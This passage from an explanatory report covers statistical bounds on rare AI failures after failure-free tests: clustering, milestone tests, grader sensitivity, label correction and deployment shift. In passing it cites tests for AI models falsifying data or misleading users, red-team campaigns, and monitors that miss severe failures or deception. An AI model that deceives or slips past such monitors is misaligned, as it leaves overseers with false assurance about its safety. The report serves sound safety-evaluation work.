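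Many cases fall in between. Suppose every dangerous query has the same failure probability q, and all other queries are safe. One answer to a dangerous query has probability q of failing, and the probability of at least one failure in 100 answers to that query is 1 − (1 − q)^100. The 100 answers are therefore worth (1 − (1 − q)^100)/q new queries answered once.

| How often a dangerous query fails | What 100 answers to one query are worth | 95% bound from 1,000 clean queries |
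|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 new query | 3 in 1,000 |
| Half the time | 2 | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| One time in 10 | 10 | 3 in 10,000 |
| One time in 100 | 63 | 4.7 in 100,000 |
| One time in 1,000 | 95 | 3.1 in 100,000 |

A record with no failures is compatible with every row, so the tester can't tell from the results which bound applies. Without more information, the tester can claim only the 3/1,000 bound, which is always valid because 100 answers to a query are at least as likely to include a failure as one answer is.

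The tester can claim a tighter bound of 3/100,000 on the average failure rate of the 1,000 queries on the list, however much their individual rates differ, because any query that always failed would have failed on its first run. The tester needs the weaker bound only for queries that they didn't draw. For example, Apollo's 20,000 runs without falsified data, described earlier, repeated the same simulated research task. They support a bound of 0.015 percent for that task and prompt, but they are not 20,000 draws from the tasks that users might set.

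### Intra-cluster correlation and the design effect

A group of related results is called a cluster, and the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a cluster are. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines ρ as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. It is 0 when failures are pure chance and 1 when each query either always fails or never does.

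With m results in each cluster, the variance of the overall failure rate is larger than for independent results by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

This factor is called the design effect, a term from Kish's 1965 work on surveys. The effective sample size is the number of results divided by the design effect.

Kaur applies the design effect to safety suites, which often contain many prompts written from the same template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones. With 25 prompts per template, the design effect is 3.4. Adding more prompts to a template helps less and less, because the effective number per template can't exceed 1/ρ, which here is ten.

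Researchers have measured much higher correlations when they sample the same prompt repeatedly. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models that use web sources name individual people, sampled 20 answers per prompt and found a correlation of 0.258. The design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require reasoning and tools, and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77. GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.63 on the hardest questions, so 64 runs of one question were equivalent to about 1.6 independent runs.

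Prompts with different wording can also be related. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for shared passages made the standard error three times as large, so the questions were equivalent to only about 1,000 independent ones. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, which presents 250 math problems in ten languages, were equivalent to about 700 independent ones.

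For a fixed number of runs, testing more questions is usually better than repeating the same ones. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways of dividing 400 runs when the variance between questions is five times the variance within them. Running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68 percent smaller than running ten questions 40 times each.

Repeats make more sense when a new question costs much more than another run. Veterinary scientists have the same problem when farm visits are expensive. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* calculates how many cattle to test to detect an infection present in 5 percent of herds, assuming that 30 percent of the animals in an infected herd carry it. It recommends testing nine animals in each of 62 herds, or 558 animals. Testing one animal per herd would take only 199 animals but require visiting 199 herds.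 An AI developer that has to build a new simulated workplace for each scenario might likewise prefer fewer scenarios with several runs each. Like the veterinarians, it would then have to assume how often a failure appears in a scenario where it can occur.

### Bounds when a clustered test has no failures

Kaur describes using the effective sample size in the rule of three as a first-order heuristic, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, while the rule's bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures. Two sets of queries can have the same correlation but very different probabilities of producing no failures.

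With 100 answers per query and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so by this heuristic the answers to one query are worth 9.2 independent ones. If failures are rare and every dangerous query fails one time in ten, the correlation is about 0.1 and the answers are actually worth 10. The correlation is also about 0.1 if a tenth of all failures come from queries that always fail and the rest happen by chance, but then the answers are worth about 90. For rare failures, the heuristic is cautious as long as the tester has the right correlation.

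Estimating the correlation ρ is the harder problem, because a record with no failures has no variation to estimate it from. The tester has to use other data, such as milder failures of the same model, and assume that severe failures are no more clustered than the milder ones. Survey researchers have a related difficulty. *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (1998) explains that the usual exact intervals don't apply to complex surveys and proposes a simple modification for surveys with few positive results. Some versions of this method go back to the full sample size when there are no positive results, which removes the correction for clustering.

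Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model instead of the heuristic. It gives each cluster its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution like the priors in the last section. Here the distribution describes real differences between clusters, not the tester's beliefs. For a mean failure rate p and correlation ρ, its parameters are

a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ,

and the chance of no failures in a cluster of m results is

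[b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)].

The tester raises this to the power of the number of clusters and finds the p that makes the result 5 percent. The table shows the results for a suite of 520 prompts, assuming they come from 52 templates with ten prompts each.

| Assumption | 95% upper bound after a clean record |
|---|---|
| All 520 prompts are independent | 0.57% |
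| Beta-binomial model, ρ = 0.1 | 0.82% |
| Effective sample size, ρ = 0.1 | 1.09% |
| All prompts from a template pass or fail together | 5.6% |

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, with ten judgments per answer. On the balanced part of the benchmark, which had equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ten judgments were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. With a statistical model that assumed independence, all 42 of the 95 percent intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the value based on human labels. With the beta-binomial model, intervals for that rate and for the share of correct answers contained the right value about 90 percent of the time on the balanced part.

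Those errors were common enough to measure. When a test finds no failures, the beta-binomial bound depends on the assumed correlation and the assumed shape of the beta distribution. At a correlation of 0.1, 100 answers to one query count as about 23 independent answers under the assumed shape, compared with 10 and 90 in the two examples above. A tester who can't defend these assumptions should count each cluster as one trial, or draw a new query for every trial.

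### Failed prompts and failed answers

Reusing prompts also creates two failure rates that are easy to confuse. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. If each prompt counts as one trial, the observed rate is 1.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent.

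But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, for a total of 1,640, and the card does not give the number of harmful answers. If each of the four flagged prompts had at least one, there were between 4 and 20, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent of all answers. Users receive individual answers, so an estimate of the failure rate in deployment depends on this unreported number.

The share of prompts that fail also rises with the number of answers sampled per prompt, as the experiment by Angell and colleagues showed, but the share of answers that fail need not change. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested Google's small Gemma 3n E4B model on 5,694 prompts from the safety suite AIRBench, sampling five answers per prompt in one run and 150 in another. The share of unsafe answers was 0.63 percent both times, but the number of prompts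 with at least one unsafe answer rose from 84 to 290. A developer that reports the share of failed prompts therefore has to say how many answers it sampled per prompt.

Repeated sampling helps find dangerous prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater used the five-answer run to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. For Gemma, the top tenth of the ranking contained 18.7 percent of the prompts that failed in the longer run, nearly twice as many as random selection would find. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it contained 25.4 percent. However, prompts chosen because they look risky are not a random sample, so the rule of three doesn't apply to them directly.

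Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, is not a reliable way to avoid repeating prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sampled identical prompts repeatedly and found occasional failures even at a temperature of zero. Miller advises against changing the temperature for this purpose because it changes the model's behavior. A query that fails one time in 100 at the normal setting might never fail at zero, so the test could miss a failure that users will see.

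### Steps, episodes and campaigns

A whole agent episode has counted as one trial so far, but a tester could count each step instead. If each step has probability p of a failure, whatever happened before it, the earlier formula for N queries also gives the chance of at least one failure in T steps:

1 − (1 − p)^T.

At one failure in 10,000 steps, a 300-step episode has a 3 percent chance of a failure.

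Counting steps instead of episodes increases the number of trials, but it doesn't tighten the bound for episodes of the same length. Suppose a tester runs 3,000 episodes of 300 steps each without a failure. If all 900,000 steps are independent, the rule of three gives a bound of one failure in 300,000 steps. For 300-step episodes, that is one failure in 1,000 episodes, the same bound the rule gives for 3,000 episodes. Counting episodes also remains valid when the steps within an episode are related, provided the episodes are independent.

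Step counts can help predict the failure rate of longer episodes from shorter ones, but only if later steps are no more dangerous than earlier ones. With 3,000 clean episodes of ten steps, the formula bounds the failure rate of a 300-step episode at about 3 percent. But step 300 might be more dangerous than the first ten, because by then the agent may have made mistakes, read hostile instructions on a web page or gained access to more systems.

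The same problem affects OpenAI's simulation of Astra's use inside the company, which tested only final turns and gave a bound of about 55 severe failures in a million. For a new session of 20 turns, the formula gives a bound of 0.11 percent, assuming the other turns are no riskier than final ones.

Whole sessions can be related too. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports that another AI model reviewed about 4,100 simulated test sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for eight kinds of misleading behavior. If one of these behaviors never appeared in 4,100 independently drawn scenarios, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.07 percent. If the sessions instead repeated 41 scenarios 100 times each, the bound for new scenarios could be as high as 7 percent.

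The right unit is larger still when attempts build on one another. In a red-teaming campaign, an expert may send 100 prompts, changing each one in response to the last answer. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would need a different expert or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first. Thirty failed campaigns therefore support an upper bound of 9.5 percent on the chance that the next one succeeds, even if they contain 3,000 prompts.

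### Tests that start partway through a task

Some dangerous tasks have several stages, and an agent may almost never complete every stage in a test. In *Evaluating frontier models for dangerous capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues (2024) divided such tasks into milestones. They started the agent from a prepared state at each milestone and checked whether it could reach the next. On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone.

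Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, asked what those 40 failures would show about an agent that keeps trying. Here a "clean" run is one in which the agent fails to complete the dangerous step. They count each try at one milestone as an attempt and look for the largest number of attempts that keeps the chance of completing the whole task below 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails:

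| After a failed attempt | Attempts for which the 1 percent bound holds |
|---|---|
| The agent returns to the beginning | 169 |
| The agent keeps all its progress | 10 |

For an agent that returns to the beginning, the calculation starts with the largest success probabilities that are plausible given the 40 runs. In the worst case for this bound, each of the four milestones has a success probability of 8.8 percent, at which the chance of 40 straight failures is 0.912^40, or 2.5 percent. The agent needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of 0.088^4, or about one in 16,600. A streak of four can start in 166 places in 169 attempts, so the chance of completing the task is at most 166/16,600, or 1 percent. A more exact computer-assisted calculation extends this bound to 185 attempts.

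An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes, with any number of failures between them. If each attempt at a milestone has an 8.8 percent chance of success, the agent's chance of getting all four is 0.8 percent in ten attempts, 1.2 percent in 11, and over 99.9 percent in 169.

The difference grows with the number of attempts. To keep the risk below one in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, the tester needs about 1,200 clean runs if the agent starts over after every failure and 16 million if it keeps its progress. Many real agents can save files and notes, so assuming that every failure erases all progress could be a serious mistake. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cover tasks with checkpoints, where a failure erases only the progress since the last checkpoint.

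When failure does erase everything, the 40 runs also support the claim that the risk stays below 1 percent over 166 complete tries at the task. Supporting that claim with ordinary testing, which runs the whole task from the beginning, would take about 61,000 runs without a success.

In exchange, the tester has to assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in deployment than from the prepared state in the test, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. The milestone test doesn't check this. An agent that reached the third milestone by itself might have useful notes or a better plan than one that a tester placed there. *Analyzing probabilistic methods for evaluating agent capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024) found that milestone methods can underestimate how often agents complete the whole task. The calculation also fails if the agent can reach the goal without passing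 every milestone.

Correct average success rates for each milestone aren't enough to calculate the chance of completing a whole task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which every attempt in a campaign succeeds if a hidden factor is present and fails otherwise. Suppose the factor is present in 8.8 percent of campaigns. If every test is run in a new campaign, the measured success rate at each of the four milestones would be 8.8 percent. Multiplying the four rates gives a one in 16,600 chance of completing the task without a failure, but the true chance is 8.8 percent, because an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the rest in the same campaign.

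If such dependence is possible, the saving disappears. Bishop and Povyakalo showed in 2020 that if a system fails only when all its components fail, and those failures can depend on each other in any way, testing the components is no better than testing the whole system. In a task with four milestones, passing a milestone corresponds to a component failure, and completing the task corresponds to a system failure. The 40 clean milestone runs would then support a bound of only about 9 percent on the chance of completing the task in a single run, roughly the bound that 40 failed attempts at the whole task would give.

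## How do grading errors change the bound?

The bounds so far also assume that the grader makes no mistakes. Real graders miss some failures and flag some good outputs. A grader's sensitivity, s, is the share of true failures it flags, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of good outputs it flags.

### Allowing for missed failures

In any one trial, the chance of a real failure that the grader flags is sp, and the chance of a false alarm is f(1 − p). The flagged rate is therefore

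q = sp + f(1 − p).

*Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* uses the same expression to work out how many positive tests to expect in a survey.

The chance of no flags in n trials is (1 − q)^n. This is at most (1 − sp)^n, because false alarms only make a record without flags less likely. Setting (1 − sp)^n to 5 percent gives a bound of about 3/n on sp, as in the rule of three. Dividing by s gives the bound on the failure rate:

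p ≤ 3/(sn), approximately.

| Grader's sensitivity | Bound after 3 million trials with no flags | Trials for a bound of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in a million | 3.0 million |
| 80% | 1.25 in a million | 3.7 million |
| 50% | 2 in a million | 6.0 million |
| 20% | 5 in a million | 15 million |

A tester can afford to use a grader that misses many failures if they know what fraction it catches. With a grader that catches one failure in five, generating enough short chat answers for a bound of one in a million costs about $360,000, compared with $72,000 for a grader that catches every failure.

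Veterinarians use the same calculation to show that a country is free of a disease. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* describes a planned survey to detect a cattle virus if it is present in at least 3.5 percent of herds. With a blood test that has 80 percent sensitivity, the survey needs 106 herds for 95 percent confidence. The approximate formula gives 3/(0.8 × 0.035), or 107.

### Why sensitivity is hard to measure

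The same survey plan shows how uncertain the sensitivity can be. The blood test had a sensitivity of 83 percent under experimental conditions but only 59 percent in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria. The plan uses 80 percent because later field trials in Serbia and North Macedonia gave 75 to 80 percent. If the Bulgarian figure were right, the bound from 106 herds with no positive tests would be 4.7 percent instead of 3.5 percent.

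To measure a grader's sensitivity, a tester needs examples of the failure, though the number of examples is not the main problem. Suppose the grader flags all ten of the real failures a tester has. If the tester splits the allowed 5 percent chance of error equally between the sensitivity and the failure rate, they can claim a sensitivity of at least 69 percent. Showing that the failure rate is at most one in a million then takes 5.3 million trials without a flag. With 100 real failures, all flagged, it takes 3.8 million.

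To measure how many real failures a grader misses, someone has to find failures without relying on the grader. This is hard when failures are rare, because a system that fails once in a million outputs produces only about ten failures in 10 million. Developers can instead create examples by writing harmful answers or training a model to misbehave, but these may be more obvious than the failures a well-trained model produces. If a grader catches 95 percent of the created failures but only 50 percent of the real ones, a tester who uses the 95 percent figure to correct the bound will get about half the value it should have.

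A grader can also miss a whole class of failures. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the agent's automatic quality gate flagged nothing, but a human reviewer found 23 distinct defects. By the rule of three, the gate's sensitivity to such defects is at most 13 percent. If it is zero, which is possible, no number of trials supports any bound.

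In a set of 220 conversations, the language model judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so none of these notes led to a flag. A tester therefore has to measure the sensitivity of the whole grading process, including the step that turns a judge's comments into a pass or a failure.

People miss failures too. When two annotators independently checked 80 of the agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. Zhang and colleagues report that in seven of the eight conversations where the annotators disagreed, one of them had overlooked a real defect.

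A grader's sensitivity is easiest to establish when a program can check for the failure exactly, as with the leaky line of code in Reichherzer and colleagues' experiment. It is much harder to establish for failures such as deception, where the grader has to interpret what the model was doing.

### False alarms and the cost of review

Suppose a grader wrongly flags one good output in 10,000. Even if the system never fails, a test of 3 million trials will produce about 300 flags. If the tester counts them all as failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 110 in a million, far above a target of one in a million. For a system that never fails to have a 95 percent chance of finishing the test without a flag, the false-alarm rate would have to be below one in 58 million.

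*Salmonella spp. transmission in a vertically integrated poultry operation* describes the same difficulty at a much higher rate. The researchers wanted to detect *Salmonella* in 1 percent of birds, using a test with a false-alarm rate between 0 and 1 percent. At the lowest sensitivity they considered, they could calculate a sample size only by assuming no false alarms.

The usual remedy is to have a more reliable grader, often a person, review every flag. If none of the 300 flags is a real failure, the bound is again 3/(sn). If one is, the bound is 4.74/(sn), using the constant for one failure. At ten minutes per flag, the review takes 50 hours. Certifying at most one expected failure a day at 500 million queries a day would take 1.5 billion trials, which would produce 150,000 flags. Reviewing them would take 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person. That is a large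 project but a feasible one, and it takes one ten-thousandth of the time needed to review every output.

If the tester saves money by reviewing only a random half of the flags, the bound doubles, because each flagged failure has only a 50 percent chance of being reviewed. The bound also rises if the reviewer misses real failures. If the grader flags 80 percent of failures and the reviewer recognizes 90 percent of those, the combined sensitivity is 72 percent. A reviewer who has already dismissed 299 false alarms may be too quick to dismiss the one real failure.

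Reviewing flagged outputs removes false alarms but doesn't catch missed failures, because nobody reviews the outputs that the grader passed. The largest failure-free record described earlier, OpenAI's 54,218 simulated coding turns, gives a bound of 55 in a million only if the monitor would have caught every failure of the highest severity. If it catches half, the bound is 111 in a million.

### Auditing the outputs that passed

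People can check for missed failures by auditing a random sample of the outputs the grader didn't flag. If they audit 10,000 and find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 300 in a million on the rate of missed failures. An audit of this size can easily miss a serious problem. If the system fails once in 10,000 outputs and the grader misses every failure, the audit has a 37 percent chance of finding nothing.

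People would have to audit 3 million outputs to bring the bound on missed failures down to one in a million. That is as many as they would have to grade without the automatic grader.

Testers can instead lower the grader's threshold so that it flags more outputs. Suppose this raises the sensitivity from 50 to 90 percent, but also raises the share of good outputs flagged from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. In a test of 3 million trials, reviewers would have 3,000 flags to check instead of 300, and the bound would fall from 2 to 1.1 in a million. This is often a good trade, but testers still need evidence that the sensitivity is 90 percent.

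### Correcting the flagged rate

If reviewing every flag costs too much, the tester can try to subtract the expected false alarms. Solving the formula for the flagged rate for p gives

p = (q − f)/(s − f).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) proposed it for medicine, where the share of positive tests can be a poor estimate of how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for tests graded by a language model.

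*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3 percent) were positive. The test had a sensitivity of 94.1 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3.1 percent, so the corrected estimate is 2.4 percent. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, because the study that measured it included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

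False alarms are a far worse problem when the failure is rare. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, 3 million trials produce an average of 300 false alarms, and the count typically varies by about 17. A system that fails once in a million trials would add only three flags, too few for the tester to distinguish from chance.

A longer test can help if the tester knows the false-alarm rate exactly. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes a method that passes a population if the number of positive tests stays below a cutoff. For a target of one in a million and a grader that never misses a failure, such a test would need about 1.1 billion trials to pass a perfect system 95 percent of the time. Reviewing the flagged trials would reduce that to 3 million.

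In practice, the tester also has to estimate the false-alarm rate. If the estimate is off by 1 percent, such as 1.01 in 10,000 instead of 1.00, the error is as large as the target failure rate. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 1 percent would take about 100 million outputs already known to be good.

The corrected estimate is negative whenever the flagged rate is below the assumed false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction with a GPT-5.4 classifier that has a false-alarm rate of 3.2 percent, and replaces any negative result with zero. Such a zero means only that false alarms could account for all the flags. The correction also gives a rate of zero or less for the coffee agent's gate, which flagged nothing in the batch with 23 defects.

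*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate also becomes unstable when a grader flags good outputs almost as often as bad ones, because s − f is then close to zero and dividing by it magnifies every error. A better grader solves that problem, but even a grader with perfect sensitivity gives unreliable estimates when failures are much rarer than its false alarms.

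### Combining human labels with model grades

In several newer methods, people label a small random sample of outputs and a model grades a much larger one. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed one for certification. They convert the target failure rate u into a target flagged rate, f + (s − f)u, and pass the system if the model flags outputs at a rate clearly below that target. They estimate s and f from the human labels, and make the test stricter to allow for errors in those estimates.

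Their main example uses a target failure rate of 25 percent, 100 human labels and 10,000 model grades. At a target of one in a million, the method would need far more human labels than it saves. If the model grader has perfect sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, their formula implies that people would have to label about 270 million good outputs for a perfect system to pass even half the time. Without the model grader, 3 million human labels would be enough.

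Prediction-powered inference doesn't require separate estimates of s and f. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) to give valid confidence intervals without assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. Suppose a model flags 3 percent of 100,000 outputs. In a separate sample of 1,000, it flags 2.8 percent, while people find failures in 3.5 percent. The model's rate is 0.7 points too low there, so adding 0.7 points to the original 3 percent gives a corrected estimate of 3.7 percent. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that such an estimate is right on average even if the model is biased.

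How many labels this saves depends on how closely the model's grades track the human ones. According to Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, the limit for a refined version of the method is the squared correlation between the two:

(s − f)² × p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)].

The table applies this formula to a grader with 90 percent sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000.

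| True failure rate | Largest share of human labels saved |
|---|---|
| One in 100 | 89% |
| One in 1,000 | 81% |
| One in 10,000 | 43% |
| One in 100,000 | 7% |
| One in a million | 0.8% |

Once failures are much rarer than one in 10,000, almost every flag is a false alarm, so the savings disappear. The confidence intervals also become unreliable. If people label 10,000 outputs from a system that fails once in a million, there is a 99 percent chance that they see no failures. If the grading model flags none of those outputs either, the correction is zero and appears to have no uncertainty, however many failures the model misses elsewhere. This is the same problem as the error bar that shrinks to zero when a test finds no failures.

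People can also label the outputs that the model is least sure about, and weight them to correct for the uneven selection. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, developed a method of this kind that updates the model as labels arrive. Their original variance formula sometimes made intervals too narrow when there were few labels, so they added a correction. Their guarantee for the intervals still holds only as the number of labels grows large.

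Shen and colleagues instead use constrained maximum-likelihood estimation. They find the values of p, s and f that make the human labels and model grades jointly most probable, while restricting s and f to ranges calculated from the human labels. The restriction can bias the estimate slightly, but it prevents a small sample from producing implausible values. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with the alternatives. A version that grouped the outputs by the model's confidence reduced it by up to about 30 percent.

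The lowest failure rate in their experiments was 1 percent, in a simulation with 10,000 model grades. Even with a grader that had 99 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the average estimate with 100 human labels was 1.8 percent, about twice the true rate, and the root-mean-square error was 7.7 percentage points. A likely reason is that a sample of 100 outputs has a 37 percent chance of containing no failures, which leaves no data for estimating the grader's sensitivity.

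At a failure rate of one in a million, 100 human labels would almost never include a failure, so the allowed range for the sensitivity would run from 12.5 to 87.5 percent, the middle three-quarters of the method's uniform prior. An error in the assumed false-alarm rate would bias the result about a million times as much as an equal error in the sensitivity.

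## Does a bound from the test hold in real use?

Even with a perfect grader, a test with no failures bounds the failure rate only on the test distribution. The failure rate in use is an average of the same per-query failure probabilities, but weighted by how often real users send each query. If users mostly send queries that were rare in the test, the two rates can be very different.

Kaur gives the extreme case, in which a model fails on every query of one kind and on no others. If that kind is very rare in the test but makes up almost all real traffic, the model will probably pass the test and then fail nearly every time in use. This can happen with a test of any size, so a developer who wants to apply the bound to real use has to know how the distribution of test queries relates to that of real queries.

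### Three links between the test and real use

Suppose no kind of query is more than w times as common in real use as in the test. Each kind then adds at most w times as much to the failure rate in real use as it does in the test, so after n trials without a failure, the bound for real use is 3w/n.

A developer can guarantee an upper limit on w by including real queries in the test. If half the test queries are a random sample of real traffic and testers write the rest, w is at most 2, whatever the testers write. This limit holds only while the traffic stays the same. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a study of systems that answer only when they are confident enough, gives an example of a large difference between two sets of queries. Requests outside the system's scope made up 6.25 percent of its evaluation pool but 18.18 percent of the benchmark's official test set, so w was at least 2.9.

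A second link uses the total variation distance, d. This is the largest gap, over all possible categories of query, between a category's share of real traffic and its share of the test. The failure rate in use can exceed the rate in the test by at most d. In the worst case, the queries that fail are the ones that are more common in use than in the test.

A claim of one in a million therefore needs a d below about one in a million, which is practically impossible to show. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 3 million real queries to show that even one kind of query missing from the test makes up less than a millionth of traffic. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023), which uses a related distance to compare simulated and real robots, notes that more precise bounds are more sensitive to such differences. A d of 1 percent raises a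 bound of 25 percent to 26 percent, but it raises a bound of one in a million to about 1 percent, which is 10,000 times higher.

If a kind of query is missing from the test, no value of w is large enough, and the developer has to add that kind's whole share of traffic to the bound. In OpenAI's usage data, described earlier, 7.8 percent of messages involved images or other media. For a service with the same mix and 500 million queries a day, a text-only test could not rule out 39 million failures a day. A model probably wouldn't fail on every one of those queries, but the evidence for that has to come from outside the text-only test.

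The table starts from 3 million clean trials.

| What the developer knows about real use | Bound on the failure rate in use | Failures a day the bound allows, at 500 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the test | 1 in a million | 500 |
| No kind of query is more than 10 times as common as in the test | 10 in a million | 5,000 |
| Total variation distance of at most one in a million | 2 in a million | 1,000 |
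| Total variation distance of at most 1 percent | 1 percent | 5 million |
| One query in 1,000 is of a kind missing from the test, and the rest match | 0.1 percent | 500,000 |

### Testing each kind of query separately

Developers often know roughly what people use their system for, so they can sort queries into kinds, which statisticians call strata, and test each kind. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) worked out a bound for this situation, with nuclear reactor protection systems in mind.

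Let t1, t2, … be the strata's shares of real traffic, n1, n2, … the numbers of clean trials, and q1, q2, … the unknown failure rates. The chance of a clean record is about exp(−(n1q1 + n2q2 + …)). At 95 percent confidence, the sum n1q1 + n2q2 + … can therefore be at most 3. The failure rate in use is t1q1 + t2q2 + …, and it is highest when the whole allowance of 3 goes to the stratum with the most traffic per trial. This gives

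failure rate in use ≤ 3 × the largest value of ti/ni.

Suppose one query in 10,000 is about dangerous chemicals, and the developer can afford 3 million trials.

| Trials on ordinary queries | Trials on chemical queries | Bound for all traffic | Bound for chemical queries alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,999,700 | 300 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 | 2 in a million | 2 in a million |
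| 0 | 3,000,000 | 99.99 percent | 1 in a million |

Testing more chemical queries raises the bound for all traffic because it leaves fewer trials for ordinary queries. Dividing the trials in proportion to traffic gives the lowest overall bound.

Oversampling a suspected danger zone still gives a much tighter bound for that zone. It can also tighten the overall bound if the developer has reason to believe that other queries are safer. For example, suppose ordinary queries fail at most a thousandth as often as chemical ones. The equal split in the second row then supports an overall bound of 2.2 in a billion, while the proportional split still gives one in a million. The improvement depends entirely on the belief about ordinary queries, which a test without failures does not verify.

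The mix of demands in the test may also differ from the mix in real use. In an example by Bishop and Povyakalo, 3,000 tests without a failure cover five classes of demand, with six tests, or 0.2 percent, in the rarest class. If the classes are as common in use as in the test, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 percent. If the rarest class instead makes up 10.2 percent of real demands, the bound rises to 5.1 percent by the simple formula, or 4.0 percent by an exact calculation.

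A modest number of extra tests protects the bound against changes in the mix of classes. With 300 more tests of the rarest class, the bound stays below about 0.23 percent even if any one class grows by ten percentage points. Adding 300 tests to every class, or 1,500 in total, keeps it at 0.1 percent. An AI developer with 3 million trials could prepare for chemical queries to grow from one in 10,000 to one in 100 by adding 29,700 trials on them, about 1 percent of the total. This works only for kinds of query that the developer has anticipated.

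### How closely do benchmarks resemble real queries?

Kaur compared two of the safety suites described earlier, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by the words in each query and by a neural network's representation of its meaning. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19, depending on the method, but their similarity to the real queries was about 0.06. The two benchmarks were about as different from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between them is weak evidence about ordinary use.

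The low similarity is unsurprising, since the benchmarks contain harmful requests and most people ask for other things. Kaur acknowledges that the real queries represent ordinary use, while deployment also includes deliberate attacks. A benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary traffic and still resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur could not find one and considers it a higher priority than larger benchmarks.

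These similarity scores also cannot replace w or d in the formulas, because two sets of queries can look alike on average even when one lacks the rare queries that cause failures.

### Replaying real traffic before release

A more direct approach is to replay conversations that people had with the previous model and have the new model write the last answer, as OpenAI did with its employees' coding tasks to test GPT-6 Astra. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, applied this method to ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A grader model checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, the researchers used the same grader on real traffic to check their forecasts.

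The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replay predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual test with difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the replay was no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

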